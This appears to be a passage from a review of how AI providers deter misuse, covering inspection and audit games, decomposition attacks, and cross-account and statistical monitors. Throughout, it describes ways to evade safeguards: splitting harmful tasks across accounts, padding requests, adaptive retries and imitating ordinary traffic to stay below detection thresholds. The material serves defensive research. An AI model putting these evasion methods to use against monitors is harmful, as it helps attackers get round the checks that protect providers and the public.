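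The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that criminals weigh their gain against the chance and severity of punishment, which suggests that harsher punishment reduces crime. That reasoning treats the chance of inspection as fixed. In the inspection game, each side's incentives change only the other side's behaviour, so a harsher penalty changes how often inspectors inspect but not how often people offend. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, trace this "paradox of penalties" to work by George Tsebelis in 1989 and 1990. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, calls it the "strategic incentive effect".

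Agarwal and colleagues found the same problem when they trained one AI model to solve tasks and another to audit the answers. Punishing the solver more can reduce the auditor's reason to check, so they adjusted both models' rewards during training. In a coding test, the share of tasks on which the solver submitted a wrong answer fell from 61.9% to 28.6%, but stayed near 60% when rewards were fixed. They ran each method only once. A provider also couldn't copy the approach directly, because it doesn't control an attacker's rewards.

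*Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut, 2009) introduced a laboratory experiment to test the paradox on people. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) reports results from 196 participants in Leipzig. Participants first earned money in a quiz. Half of them could then steal from one another, and each of the others could pay to inspect one potential thief. They played 15 rounds with a low fine and 15 with a high one, with the order varying between sessions.

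A successful theft gained 5 points. A caught thief lost a net 1 point under the low fine and 20 under the high one, so the thief's payoffs match the example above with *f* = 1 and *f* = 20. Theory predicted that the high fine would cut inspection from 83% to 20% and leave theft at 50%. The high fine reduced both, but inspection fell by less than predicted.

Rauhut and Junker attribute the difference to limits on human reasoning. They simulated players who misjudged the risk of inspection and players who made partly random decisions, and concluded that people do both. In their view, harsher penalties work because people don't fully anticipate one another. An attacker who runs hundreds of accounts and calculates the odds may act more as the theory predicts than these participants did.

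Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, tested what people infer from a harsh penalty. In their experiment with 675 people, some participants could take money intended for the German Red Cross. They knew the penalty but not the chance of detection. Another participant, the enforcer, had chosen that chance, and a higher one cost more. When someone had deliberately set the penalty, enforcers chose higher detection rates for higher penalties, the opposite of what the paradox predicts. But the potential takers' estimates of detection hardly changed with the penalty. A provider therefore can't rely on harsh bans to convince attackers that it is watching closely.

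### Committing to inspect

Suppose the provider instead commits to inspecting just over 20% of sessions, and attackers believe it. Misuse then has a negative expected payoff, so attackers refrain, and the provider's cost falls from 1.25 to about 0.2 per session. The paradox arises only when the provider can't commit. With commitment, doubling the penalty lowers the cost further, to about 0.11, because the provider needs to inspect only 11% of sessions.

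Commitment is hard to sustain because successful deterrence leaves reviewers with nothing to find. A manager who sees a team spend money and catch nobody may cut its budget, and misuse will return once attackers notice.

Agarwal and colleagues cite economic research on delegating inspections to a separate supervisor with its own rewards. For example, a provider could pay an outside firm for a fixed number of inspections. Delegation can restore the commitment to inspect, but the supervisor may collude with the people it inspects. Agarwal and colleagues also cite David Rahman's proposal to keep monitors honest by occasionally arranging violations for them to find. A provider could plant test sessions to measure its reviewers' effort even when no real attackers are active.

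The number of attackers caught is a poor measure of how much monitoring took place. Inspecting 20% of sessions when 5% are harmful catches as many attackers as inspecting 50% when 2% are harmful. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* analyses an authority that relies on an agent to do the monitoring and sees only the number caught. If several levels of monitoring would produce the same number, the authority can induce the agent to choose only the lowest. Harsher punishment can then reduce deterrence by lowering the maximum level of monitoring that the authority can induce. These results reverse if the agent strongly wants to reduce crime for its own sake.

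Whether commitment is worthwhile also depends on how many customers would ever consider misuse. The provider can't tell these customers from the rest, so it has to inspect a fifth of all sessions to deter them. If a fraction θ of sessions belong to potential attackers, doing nothing costs 50θ per session and deterrence costs about 0.2, so deterrence is worthwhile only if θ is above 0.4%. Without commitment, the provider wouldn't inspect at all unless θ was above 2.5%.

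This condition is hard to meet when misuse is rare. In the earlier example of ten harmful conversations in a million, only about one flag in a thousand was correct. Inspecting a fifth of the flags would cost 0.2 per flag to prevent an average loss of 0.05. If a missed attack did 5,000 of harm instead of 50, the average loss would be 5 per flag, and the same inspections would easily be worth it.

### Choosing the punishment

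If severe penalties have no downside for a provider that can commit to an inspection policy, harsher ones always look better, since they reduce the inspections it needs and nobody attacks anyway. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) adds a loss for the defender that grows with the severity of punishment. The auditor chooses how often to audit each target and a punishment level *x* between 0 and 1, and loses *ax* whether or not it punishes anyone. In a hospital, this could represent the work lost when staff fear severe penalties. An AI provider might lose honest customers who worry that one mistake could get them banned.

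Suppose a penalty of *f* costs the provider 0.002*f* per session in this way. The total cost of deterrence is then

5/(5 + *f*) + 0.002*f*.

A penalty of 20 gives a total of 0.24. The best penalty is 45, which lets the provider inspect only 10% of sessions and reduces the total to 0.19. A penalty of 95 brings the total back to 0.24.

The calculation is harder with several targets because the defender chooses both the chance of an audit and the punishment, and the attacker's expected loss depends on the product of the two. Fixing the punishment makes the problem linear, like the earlier problem of spreading coverage across targets. But the defender's payoff can rise and fall several times as the punishment increases, so a simple search over punishment levels may settle on the wrong one.

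Blocki and colleagues show that in the best plan with some punishment and more than one audited target, the auditor treats each other target in one of two ways. It either never audits the target or audits it just enough to make it as attractive as the one the attacker chooses. This leaves a manageable number of cases to check. Their main theorem gives a method that solves each case of the attacker's choice to within any error ε in time proportional to

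*n*⁵*K* + *n*⁴ log(1/ε),

where *n* is the number of targets and *K* the number of bits used for each input. Because of the logarithm, demanding much greater precision adds little work.

A second paper, *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2014), allows for several auditors, each able to audit only some targets. For instance, a provider might have biology reviewers who can't judge malware. The paper also allows a different punishment for each target, so a provider could suspend spammers and permanently ban malware developers. Both papers assume that the defender knows how much each attack is worth and how much each punishment hurts.

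### Customers who lie about who they are

Some misuse begins with a false claim. If a provider relaxes its safeguards for security professionals, other customers have a reason to claim to be professionals too. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies this problem for welfare benefits, loans and taxes. A principal, such as a government agency, commits to a probability of auditing each kind of claim. The applicants then settle on the equilibrium that is worst for the principal.

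One of their examples has equal numbers of two types of applicant, which for the provider could be ordinary customers and professionals. An ordinary customer gains 1 by telling the truth and 2 by posing as a professional, but a liar loses 4 if audited. With audit probability *p*, lying is worth 2 − 4*p* on average, so ordinary customers tell the truth if *p* is above 25%. Just above 25%, the principal's payoff is close to 1.875. At exactly 25%, ordinary customers are indifferent, and in the worst case they all lie, leaving the principal with 0.25. No policy is optimal, because the principal can always do slightly better by lowering *p* closer to 25%.

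Das and colleagues' main theorem gives an algorithm that comes as close as desired to the best achievable payoff, in time proportional to the square of the number of types. They also prove several results about how to run such audits:

- A principal that doesn't know how common each type is can learn from repeated rounds. Its average shortfall against the best fixed policy shrinks towards zero, even if the mix of types keeps changing.
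- Adjusting the audit rates after seeing the claims gives no advantage if, from one type to the next, benefits rise at least as fast in proportion as penalties.
- If the audit budget is too small, everyone claiming the most valuable type is an equilibrium. In the two-type example, this happens with no more than one audit for every four customers.
- Higher penalties and cheaper audits never hurt the principal. It can reduce audits in proportion to the increase in penalties, so that lying is as unattractive as before.

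The last result is consistent with the paradox of penalties because the principal here can commit. All these results assume that an audit reveals every lie and that the penalty is at least as large as the benefit of the claim. The second assumption may fail if a banned customer can easily come back.

### Accounts that cost little to replace

A ban hurts an attacker only as much as losing the account does. If a banned attacker can open a new account for 1, *f* falls from 20 to 1, and the provider has to inspect more than 83% of sessions to deter misuse.

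| Attacker's loss from a ban | Inspection rate needed to deter misuse |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 83% |
| 5 | 50% |
| 20 | 20% |
| 45 | 10% |
| 95 | 5% |

Inspecting slightly too little can be worse than not inspecting at all. At an inspection rate of 80%, an attacker who keeps opening new accounts loses four on average before one attempt succeeds. The attacker's losses total 4 and the gain is 5, so the attack is still worthwhile. The four caught attempts do 40 units of harm and the successful one does 50, for a total of 90. Without inspections, an attacker who wanted only one success would have done 50.

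Bans also deter less when the attacker wants the help badly. If misuse is worth 500 to the attacker instead of 5, and a ban is a loss of 20, the ban deters the attacker only if the provider inspects more than 96% of sessions. Against such an attacker, the provider has to rely on blocking the harmful answer.

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analysed the same weakness in online communities such as eBay, where people could escape a bad reputation by registering again. In its model, players meet in random pairs. If both cooperate, each gains 1. If one cheats a cooperative partner, the cheater gains 2 and the partner loses 1. With permanent identities, players can sustain almost complete cooperation by punishing anyone who cheated in the previous round.

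When new identities are free, established players sometimes cheat newcomers, who have to cooperate anyway to earn a good reputation. Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does much better than this in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes. If newcomers replace 10% of players each round, this arrangement loses about 5% of the gains from full cooperation.

A provider could give new customers lower usage limits and stricter filters, so that an attacker with an established account would have more to lose. If opening an account costs 1 and the provider inspects 20% of sessions, these restrictions would have to add at least 19 to the attacker's cost. Honest new customers would face similar restrictions. Waiting periods are an especially weak deterrent, because an attacker can wait on a hundred accounts at once.

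Entry fees avoid some of this waste, since the provider receives what the customer pays. But Friedman and Resnick show that a single fee can exclude poor users and still fail to deter rich ones. In their example, a given sum matters a hundred times more to a poor player than to a rich one. A fee high enough to deter a well-funded criminal group might therefore exclude most students.

A refundable deposit would cost honest users less, but someone has to decide who forfeits it. Friedman and Resnick consider this a drawback because internet users often distrust central authorities. A provider already decides whom to ban, although customers might not trust it to hold their money as well.

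Identity checks make accounts harder to replace and place little burden on honest customers, but they reduce privacy. Friedman and Resnick propose a compromise in which an intermediary verifies a person's identity and certifies one permanent pseudonym for them. The intermediary uses a blind signature, which lets it certify the pseudonym without seeing it, much as someone can sign a letter inside a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. A provider could then ban someone permanently without learning their name.

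With such a system, *f* depends largely on how much it costs to borrow, buy or steal another person's identity, which may not be much for an attacker who already runs a network of accounts. A banned attacker could also move to another provider. Friedman and Resnick suggest that several communities could share one system of pseudonyms, so that a ban from one could lead to a ban from the rest. AI providers could do the same, but an innocent user banned by mistake at one provider would then be banned at the others too.

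### When inspections make mistakes

If an inspection recognises misuse only with probability *q*, the inspection rate needed for deterrence rises to *g*/(*q*(*g* + *f*)). With *f* = 20 and *q* = 80%, the required rate rises from 20% to 25%. With *f* = 1, no inspection rate is high enough, because even if the provider inspected every session, an attacker would expect to gain 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2. Without commitment, missed misuse also makes inspections less useful to the provider, so at *q* = 80% the equilibrium rate of misuse rises from 2.5% to about 3.1%.

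Wrongful bans weaken deterrence for customers who might otherwise use the model honestly, because honesty no longer fully protects their accounts. If an inspection leads to a ban for an honest user with probability *e*, such a customer stays honest only if the inspection rate is above

*g*/(*q*(*g* + *f*) − *ef*).

With *f* = 20, *q* = 80% and *e* = 5%, this is 26.3%. Agarwal and colleagues find a similar result for their AI auditor: deterrence depends on how much more often an audit flags bad answers than good ones. Wrongful bans make no difference to an attacker who would not use the service except to misuse it.

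A harsher penalty barely changes honest users' average loss but concentrates it on fewer people. Suppose inspections catch all misuse but wrongly ban 5% of the honest users they examine, and potential attackers would stay away if they weren't misusing the service. With a penalty of 20, the provider inspects 20% of sessions and wrongly bans the user in 1% of them. With a penalty of 40, it inspects 11% and wrongly bans the user in about 0.6%. If a ban hurts honest users as much as attackers, honest users' average loss per session rises from 0.20 to 0.22, and each wrongly banned user loses twice as much.

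Appeals can reduce these losses while weakening deterrence only slightly. In the example with a required inspection rate of 26.3%, an appeals process that restored half of the wrongly banned accounts and 5% of the rightly banned ones would raise the required rate only to 26.7%.

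## What can a monitor see when a task is split into harmless-looking parts?

In the inspection game, each session either is misuse or isn't, and a good enough reviewer can tell which. An attacker can avoid detection by splitting a harmful task into parts that each look harmless, which is called decomposition. A reviewer could then read every request, one at a time, and find nothing wrong.

*Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a harmless analogy in which someone building a robot could ask about battery chemistry in one chat, motor torque in another and sensor calibration in a third. No single question reveals the project, but together the answers help the person build the robot.

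### The decomposition game

The attacker has access to two models. One is weak but unrestricted, such as a downloadable model that someone has retrained to stop refusing. The other is the provider's model, which is stronger but has safeguards. The weak model can't do the task and the strong one won't, so the attacker combines them:

1. The weak model splits the task *X* into parts *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ.
2. The attacker sends each part to the strong model, perhaps in separate sessions or from separate accounts, and collects the answers *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ.
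3. The weak model combines the answers into a result for *X*.

The provider sees the parts and its own model's answers. It never sees *X* or the final step, which happens on the attacker's computer.

What the attacker gains from the strong model is called uplift. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, define it for a set of tasks *T* as

Δ(*T*) = *r*_attack(*T*) − *r*_weak(*T*),

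where *r*_attack is the share of tasks the attacker completes with the strong model's help and *r*_weak is the share the weak model completes alone. An attack that gets the strong model to reveal what the weak one already knew has an uplift of zero.

How the attacker delivers the parts also matters. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) sent the parts of two harmful tasks to nine models in three ways and counted an attempt as successful if it produced at least half of the components on a checklist. The average success rate was 18.7% when all the parts were in one message, 26% when they came one after another in a single conversation, and 37.4% when each had its own session. Separation made little difference for some models, including GPT-5.4. The simulated attacker had only black-box access and did not try to adapt to the safeguards.

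### One request at a time

Suppose a task has three parts. While the attacker is working, honest users make 10 requests equivalent to the first part, 20 equivalent to the second and 50 equivalent to the third. A monitor that judges each request alone cannot distinguish the attacker's requests from the equivalent honest ones. It can stop the task by blocking any one part, and blocking the first refuses the fewest honest requests, 10. If it blocks that part half of the time, it refuses 5 honest requests on average and the attacker succeeds half of the time.

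Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, prove that no monitor can do better if the attacker gets one try at each part and nothing visible distinguishes its requests from the honest ones. For several tasks, let *D* be the number of honest requests for each task's least requested part, added up over all the tasks. If the provider accepts refusing *B* honest requests on average, the attacker's success rate on the least protected task is at least

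1 − *B*/*D*,

or zero if *B* is larger than *D*. In the example, *D* is 10 and *B* is 5.

A better classifier wouldn't change this, because the request contains nothing more to find. The provider is in a much stronger position if the task includes a part that honest users hardly ever ask for, because it can block that part with almost no effect on them.

### How much an answer gives away

Decomposition also makes it harder to say which answers are harmful, since each one may bring the attacker only slightly closer to the goal. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, measure this progress by how much the attacker's belief in the correct answer to a harmful question changes. If the attacker gives the correct answer a probability of *p*_before at the start and *p*_after at the end, the information leakage is

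*p*_after × log(*p*_after / *p*_before).

Raising the probability from 10% to 90% gives a leakage of 0.9 × log 9, or about 1.98 with natural logarithms. Raising it from 0.1% to 0.9% is also a ninefold increase, but the leakage is only 0.02. Glukhov and colleagues multiply by *p*_after because an attacker who still thinks the correct answer is very unlikely has gained little of use.

A provider could try to keep the expected leakage from each answer below a limit ε, whatever the attacker believed beforehand. If the answers are suitably independent, *k* answers leak at most *k*ε in total. Otherwise the bound has an extra term for their dependence. To keep the total below 1 over 100 requests, the provider would have to limit each answer to 0.01. It would also need to know *k*, which is difficult when an attacker can keep opening new accounts.

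The simplest way to meet such a limit is to answer only a random fraction of requests and return something useless for the rest. If an answer could leak up to 0.5 and the limit is 0.05, the provider can answer one request in ten. Honest users who send the same kinds of requests then get a tenth of the value they otherwise would.

Glukhov and colleagues prove that every method faces a trade-off, though a cleverer method might lose less. Roughly, an honest user can learn a lot only about questions that the harmful knowledge doesn't answer. A vaccine researcher who asks the same question as the attacker can learn little more than the provider allows the attacker to learn.

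No provider could calculate ε for a real model, because the definition covers every possible set of questions and every starting belief. The measure is easier to use in experiments with multiple-choice questions, where a weak model's beliefs are the probabilities it gives to the options. Glukhov and colleagues took questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity from WMDP, a public test of hazardous knowledge, and kept those that safety filters flagged. Small open-weight models could then send up to six queries to a larger model behind such filters, and could see its answers but not how the filters worked. Decomposition leaked more information than PAIR, an automated jailbreaking method, and set off the filters less often.

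### Measuring uplift on questions that models refuse

Brown and colleagues argue that WMDP is a poor test of uplift because strong models usually answer its questions when asked directly. Two Claude models answered more than 99.9% of them. They therefore used GPT-4.1 to rewrite WMDP questions into more dangerous ones, and kept a question only if it passed three tests:

- Several strong models willing to answer it agreed on the answer.
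- Safety-trained Claude models refused it.
- Weak models got it wrong in at least four of five attempts.

About 1% of the candidate questions passed all the tests, leaving 50 on biology, and the same process produced 15 on cybersecurity. The last test cut the biology set from 1,227 questions to 50, so a weak model already helped somewhat with most of the questions that Claude refused. The agreement test only approximates expert checking, and some of the "correct" answers may be wrong.

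The attacker in the main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model that did no better than guessing on these questions. The attacker could query the strong model up to 12 times per question. The table shows the percentage of biology questions the attacker got right. For the decomposition column, the researchers first trained the small model on harmless examples of how to split up a question.

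| Strong model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 18.7 | 50.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 46.7 | 46.0 |
| o3 | 31.3 | 56.7 | 68.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 88.7 | 82.0 |

Decomposition had its largest advantage over jailbreaks with GPT-5, which refused nearly all the full questions but answered 48.3% of the parts. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so GPT-5 provided an uplift of about 25 percentage points.

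The uplift also depends on how capable the attacker's own model is. Qwen3-235B, a much larger open-weight model, scored 73% both alone and with GPT-5's help. As open-weight models improve, a provider's safeguards therefore matter less for any fixed set of tasks, and researchers have to keep finding harder questions to measure uplift.

Brown and colleagues then tested how well a monitor could detect the parts. They measured this by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen harmful request a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Llama Guard 3, an open-weight safety classifier, scored 0.60 on parts and 0.71 on jailbreaks. After training on examples of the same attacks, it scored 0.76 on parts and 0.89 on jailbreaks.

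This training favoured the defender, since a provider rarely has a sample of the exact attack it will face. But the test was harder than everyday monitoring in one respect, because the harmless examples were parts of ordinary WMDP questions and so covered the same hazardous subjects as the harmful ones.

### A memory for each account

A stateful monitor combines evidence across requests, sessions or accounts. The simplest kind rereads an account's most recent requests, say the last 30. An attacker who expects this can send 30 harmless requests after each part, so the monitor never sees two parts together.

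Brown and colleagues instead kept the 30 most suspicious requests from the account's whole history and gave them to a classifier. This raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama 3 70B as the classifier, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the smaller Llama Guard. With the threshold set to catch 90% of attackers, only 13% to 19% of flags were correct, depending on how much harmless padding the attackers used. The attackers padded their requests because they knew the provider might keep a history, but they didn't learn from the monitor's reactions and each had only one account.

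A list of the most suspicious requests can also leave out a part that looks entirely innocent. Isak and Dressman's monitor, Magnet, is meant to avoid this. Experts list the components of each kind of attack in advance. The monitor permanently ticks off each component an account obtains, and flags the account once it has obtained a set fraction of the list. If an attack has eight components and the fraction is three quarters, the monitor flags the account at the sixth, whether that takes a day or a year. Adding unrelated requests doesn't change the count. However, a busy security engineer might also collect six components over a year and be flagged, and the lists can't include attacks that the experts didn't think of. The design also assumes that an attacker stays on one account.

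For each new request, Liao and colleagues search for earlier ones that might belong to the same task. They trained a small model to recognise requests that serve the same goal even if they are about different subjects. A second model then reads the new and retrieved requests together and judges what the user is trying to do. In the best combination they tested, recall rose from about 50% with one retrieved request to 77% with five. Giving the judge five genuine parts of the same task raised recall only to 78%, so most of the remaining misses came from the judge, not the search.

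The search's top result belonged to the right task about 96% of the time in a bank of 50,000 everyday requests, but this fell to 77% when Liao and colleagues added five similar requests from other tasks for each one they tested. They had another model reword the attackers' requests, but no attacker in the test knew how the search worked. A provider using this method would have to store and search a large amount of private conversation, and might block an honest user because of someone else's unrelated questions.

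### Looking across accounts

An attacker can defeat a monitor that keeps a separate memory for each account by using a different account for each part of the task. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026), also led by Davis Brown, studies this problem.

In the attack built for testing, a supervisor, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, splits a hacking exercise into parts and gives each one to a separate GPT-5.2 agent that doesn't know the overall aim. The supervisor solved none of ten hard exercises alone, but between 37% and 40% with up to ten agents. GLM-5, a stronger open-weight model, solved 90% both alone and as a supervisor giving disguised parts to agents. The split attack could take more than twice as many actions before a standard monitor caught it as an attack that kept all the parts in a single conversation.

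The new monitor processes each request in five steps:

1. A standard monitor reads the request and its conversation and gives them a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. An embedding model turns the text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. The monitor compares this list with the average of each existing cluster of earlier requests. The request joins the nearest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
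4. The cluster stores its most suspicious requests, whichever accounts they came from, and discards duplicates.
5. If the new request is suspicious but not enough to refuse outright, or if the highest scores in the cluster add up to more than a set threshold, a language model reads the stored requests together and decides whether to refuse the new one.

Suppose the standard monitor refuses any request that scores above 0.9, and a cluster gets a closer look if its top five scores add up to at least 2.5. Five accounts that each send a request scoring 0.55 would all pass the standard monitor, but their total of 2.75 would trigger the closer look.

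Clustering makes this fast enough for live traffic. If 100,000 earlier conversations fall into 1,000 clusters, the monitor compares each new request with 1,000 clusters instead of 100,000 conversations. For about 99% of requests, the delay was close to that of the standard monitor. The rest took longer, mostly because the language model had to read the stored requests.

Brown and colleagues mixed the attacks into harmless traffic that came mainly from coding agents. In the table, recall is the share of campaigns in which the monitor refused at least one harmful request, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless conversations in which it refused any request.

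| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Cross-account | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Cross-account | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Cross-account | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |

The cross-account monitor also detected attacks about 30% earlier. But refusing one request doesn't necessarily stop a campaign, because the attacker may already have what it needs or may get the missing part from another account.

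The false alarms would be a serious problem at scale. A rate of 1.47% means about 400 refusals in the 27,200 harmless conversations of one test stream, or about 14,700 in a million. Brown and colleagues also report that the advantage over the standard monitor narrows as harmless traffic grows. Even their larger test had far more harmful traffic than a provider would expect for the most serious kinds of misuse.

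The attackers in the table disguised their requests, but not in ways designed to defeat clustering. To test the monitor against better-informed attackers, six of the paper's authors spent two months attacking successive versions of it. They could see its suspicion scores and how it grouped their requests, and they could wipe its memory and start again. This was more access than an informed attacker would normally have. They made over 100,000 attacks under 1,159 user identities.

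The monitor had two weaknesses. Changes in vocabulary could scatter the parts of one attack over neighbouring clusters, so that none looked suspicious enough. Ambiguous requests could also stay in a cluster's memory too long and cause false alarms. Brown and colleagues then had the monitor consult several related clusters at once and show the language model only the most suspicious entries.

The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the testers reused variations of the same jailbreak across accounts. It caught 82% of the sessions in which testers planted misleading text for the language model to read. The monitor can therefore detect some informed attacks, but the recall figures in the table come from the automated attack. An attacker with the testers' knowledge would probably evade the monitor more often, and measuring how much more often requires tests in which the attacker adapts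 to the final version of the monitor.

### When honest users want the same parts

Three months later, Sun and colleagues reached a much more pessimistic result. They built 91 programming tasks that models refuse to do, split them into 365 parts, and collected 11,393 harmless requests for the same parts. They allowed each monitor to refuse at most 1% of these matched requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. Within those limits, their adaptation of the cross-account monitor blocked nothing, and the best of the eight practical monitors they tested let 97.6% of attacks succeed.

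The limits on false alarms were stricter than in the earlier study, but the main reason for the difference is probably the harmless traffic. Brown and colleagues used ordinary coding and web tasks, which would rarely have included requests for pieces of a hacking exercise. Sun and colleagues surrounded every attack with honest requests for exactly the same things. Their traffic was artificial, and nobody outside the providers knows how often real users ask for the parts of a given harmful task.

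Sun and colleagues explain the difficulty by comparing two situations. In one, three strangers each ask for a different part and never meet. In the other, one attacker makes the same three requests from three accounts and combines the answers. If the text, timing and account details are identical, any monitor must treat both cases the same way. Studying the model's answers or internal activations doesn't help, because these depend only on what the provider has already seen.

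A monitor can do better if it can recognise honest users. If honest users, like attackers, arrived through fresh accounts, even an ideal monitor that identifies exactly which part each request asks for would have to refuse 17.54% of the matched requests to stop every task. If the honest requests for each part came from a stable, familiar group of accounts, the monitor could stop every task by refusing newcomers, and would refuse only 0.80% of the matched requests.

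That advantage disappears when the attacker can try again. In the favourable case, with refusals capped at 1% of matched requests, no attack succeeds if the attacker gets one attempt at each part, but 37% succeed with two attempts and 92% with sixteen. The attacker doesn't need to know how the monitor works. In a separate experiment, an attacker that saw only whether each request passed learned by trial and error which kinds of wording and accounts got through. It succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for an attacker that never changed its approach.

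Sun and colleagues also calculated that a monitor that knew who would combine the answers could stop every task without refusing any honest requests. A provider can't directly observe who will combine them, but the identity checks described earlier can link some of an attacker's accounts, and entry fees make retries more expensive. Patterns in the accounts' behaviour may also reveal that they are working together, although statistical limits restrict what a provider can infer from them.

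## How long can a campaign pass for ordinary use?

Those statistical limits matter most when the attacker knows what ordinary traffic looks like and imitates it. The attacker can spread its requests over fifty accounts, keep each account about as busy as a typical customer's, and fill much of the traffic with questions that real users ask. No single request or account looks unusual. The provider can notice only that certain requests are slightly too common across the accounts, and it needs time to be sure of that.

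*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) works out how long an attacker can pass for an ordinary user while copying the provider's model. Copying a model, or distillation, means collecting its answers to many well-chosen questions and training a smaller model to imitate them. This can take thousands of answers, so the attacker may have to look ordinary for weeks.

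### Evidence per request

In the public chat logs that Khilar studied, 1.48% of ordinary requests were useful for copying a model's skill at mathematics. Suppose an attacker raises that share to 5% in its own accounts, which the provider already suspects. Each request is a small piece of evidence about whether an account belongs to the attacker. A request from the attacker is about 3.4 times (5/1.48) as likely to be useful as one from an ordinary user, and about 0.96 times (95/98.52) as likely not to be.

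The provider combines the evidence by multiplying these ratios, or by adding their natural logarithms, which are 1.217 and −0.0364. Since 5% of the attacker's requests are useful, each request it sends adds on average

0.05 × 1.217 − 0.95 × 0.0364 = 0.026.

This average is the relative entropy of the attacker's traffic with respect to ordinary traffic. If *Q*(*x*) is the probability that the attacker sends a request of kind *x*, and *P*(*x*) is the probability that an ordinary user does, then

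*D* = the sum over all *x* of *Q*(*x*) ln(*Q*(*x*)/*P*(*x*)).

It is zero only if the two kinds of traffic have the same distribution.

If the provider raises the alarm once the product of the ratios reaches 100, the chance that it ever raises a false alarm about ordinary accounts is at most 1%. The logarithm of 100 is 4.6, so the alarm comes after about 4.6/0.026, or 175, requests. In general, a test that limits the chance of a false alarm to α takes about

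ln(1/α)/*D*

observations on average. Abraham Wald developed the test in the 1940s, and no test with the same guarantee can beat this average.

| Useful share of the attacker's requests | Evidence per request | Requests before the alarm | Useful requests among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.48% | 0 | No reliable detection | No limit |
| 2% | 0.0008 | 5,500 | 110 |
| 3% | 0.006 | 750 | 23 |
| 5% | 0.026 | 175 | 9 |
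| 10% | 0.11 | 42 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 3 | 2 |

A more patient attacker gets more useful answers before the alarm is raised, but needs far more requests to get them. The figures are a best case for the provider, because the test assumes the provider knows which accounts to watch, which requests are useful and how common those requests are in ordinary traffic.

The same formula works for weekly scores. If each week's score contributes 0.5 on average, a test with α = 1% takes about nine weeks. An attacker who halves that average doubles the wait to about 18 weeks. Imitating ordinary use therefore only delays detection, as long as some difference remains, the campaign continues, and the provider keeps adding up the evidence.

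### The square-root law

The table assumes that the attacker imitates ordinary users in every other respect. Khilar proves that this is the hardest campaign to detect. Among all campaigns in which at least a share *c* of requests is useful, the one closest to ordinary traffic consists of the requests real users send, with only the proportions changed. If the ordinary share is *p*, its relative entropy per request is

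*d*(*c*‖*p*) = *c* ln(*c*/*p*) + (1 − *c*) ln((1 − *c*)/(1 − *p*)).

Mixing questions from a maths dataset with small talk is easier to detect, because users' own maths questions are worded differently from those in a dataset.

When *c* is only slightly above *p*, the formula is close to (*c* − *p*)²/(2*p*(1 − *p*)). Halving the excess therefore cuts the evidence per request to a quarter. Over *n* requests, an attacker who wants to keep the total evidence below ln(1/α) can send about

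√(2*p*(1 − *p*)*n* ln(1/α))

useful requests more than ordinary users would. Khilar's simulated campaigns sent about 1,640 requests a week, or 19,680 in twelve weeks. Ordinary users would include about 291 useful requests in that many, and the attacker can add about 51. Sending four times as many requests only doubles the extra ones, to about 103.

The limit applies only to requests in excess of the ordinary proportions. An attacker who copies those proportions exactly can collect 10,000 useful answers by sending about 676,000 requests, and no test of the proportions will detect it. The price of the requests then protects the provider, as does the number of accounts needed to send them without unusual volume on any one account.

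Fifty-one extra answers are of little use for training a model, but they could be enough for someone who splits a harmful task into parts. The allowance is smaller for rarer requests. If a kind of request makes up only ten in a million from ordinary users, the allowance over the same twelve weeks falls to two or three. An attacker therefore has an incentive to build the task from requests that many honest users also make.

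The attacker can also hide whole accounts instead of individual requests. In Khilar's data, about 0.25% of accounts in a given week belonged to people who used the model mostly for mathematics. In a population of 100,000 accounts, that is about 250 genuine mathematics users, and the attacker can add about 14 impostors over twelve weeks before a test at the 1% level is likely to detect them. This number also grows with the square root of the population, so a hundred times as many accounts would hide about ten times as many impostors.

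### Prisoners and wardens

The square-root law comes from steganography, the practice of hiding secret messages inside innocent-looking ones. Gustavus Simmons described the standard problem in 1983. Two prisoners want to plan an escape, but a warden reads their letters and will separate them at any sign of a hidden message. In AI monitoring, the prisoners correspond to the attacker and the warden to the monitor.

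In *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, Cachin (2000) used the relative entropy between innocent letters and altered ones to measure how well a message is hidden. He showed that if this entropy is ε bits, a warden who never accuses an innocent prisoner misses a hidden message with probability at least 2^(−ε). If ε is 0.1, that probability is at least 93%. If ε is zero, the warden can do no better than guess.

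Cachin also warned that a proof of this kind is only as reliable as its model of innocent letters. For example, a well-encrypted message is indistinguishable from random bits, so it is perfectly hidden if prisoners normally send each other random bits, but no real warden would allow them to.

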